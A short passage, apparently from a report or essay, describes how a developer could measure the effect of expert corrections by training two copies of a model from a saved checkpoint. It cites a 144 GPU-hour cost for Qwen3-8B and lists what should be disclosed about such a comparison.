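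A developer can run a controlled comparison without training a frontier model twice from the beginning. It can save the model just before adding the experts' material, then train two copies from there, only one of them with that material. For Qwen3-8B, the two runs took 144 GPU-hours in total, and a frontier model would need far more. The developer could publish the result without revealing the corrections, but it would need to report how many it used, what the other copy received instead, and how many errors each copy made on the same held-out questions.
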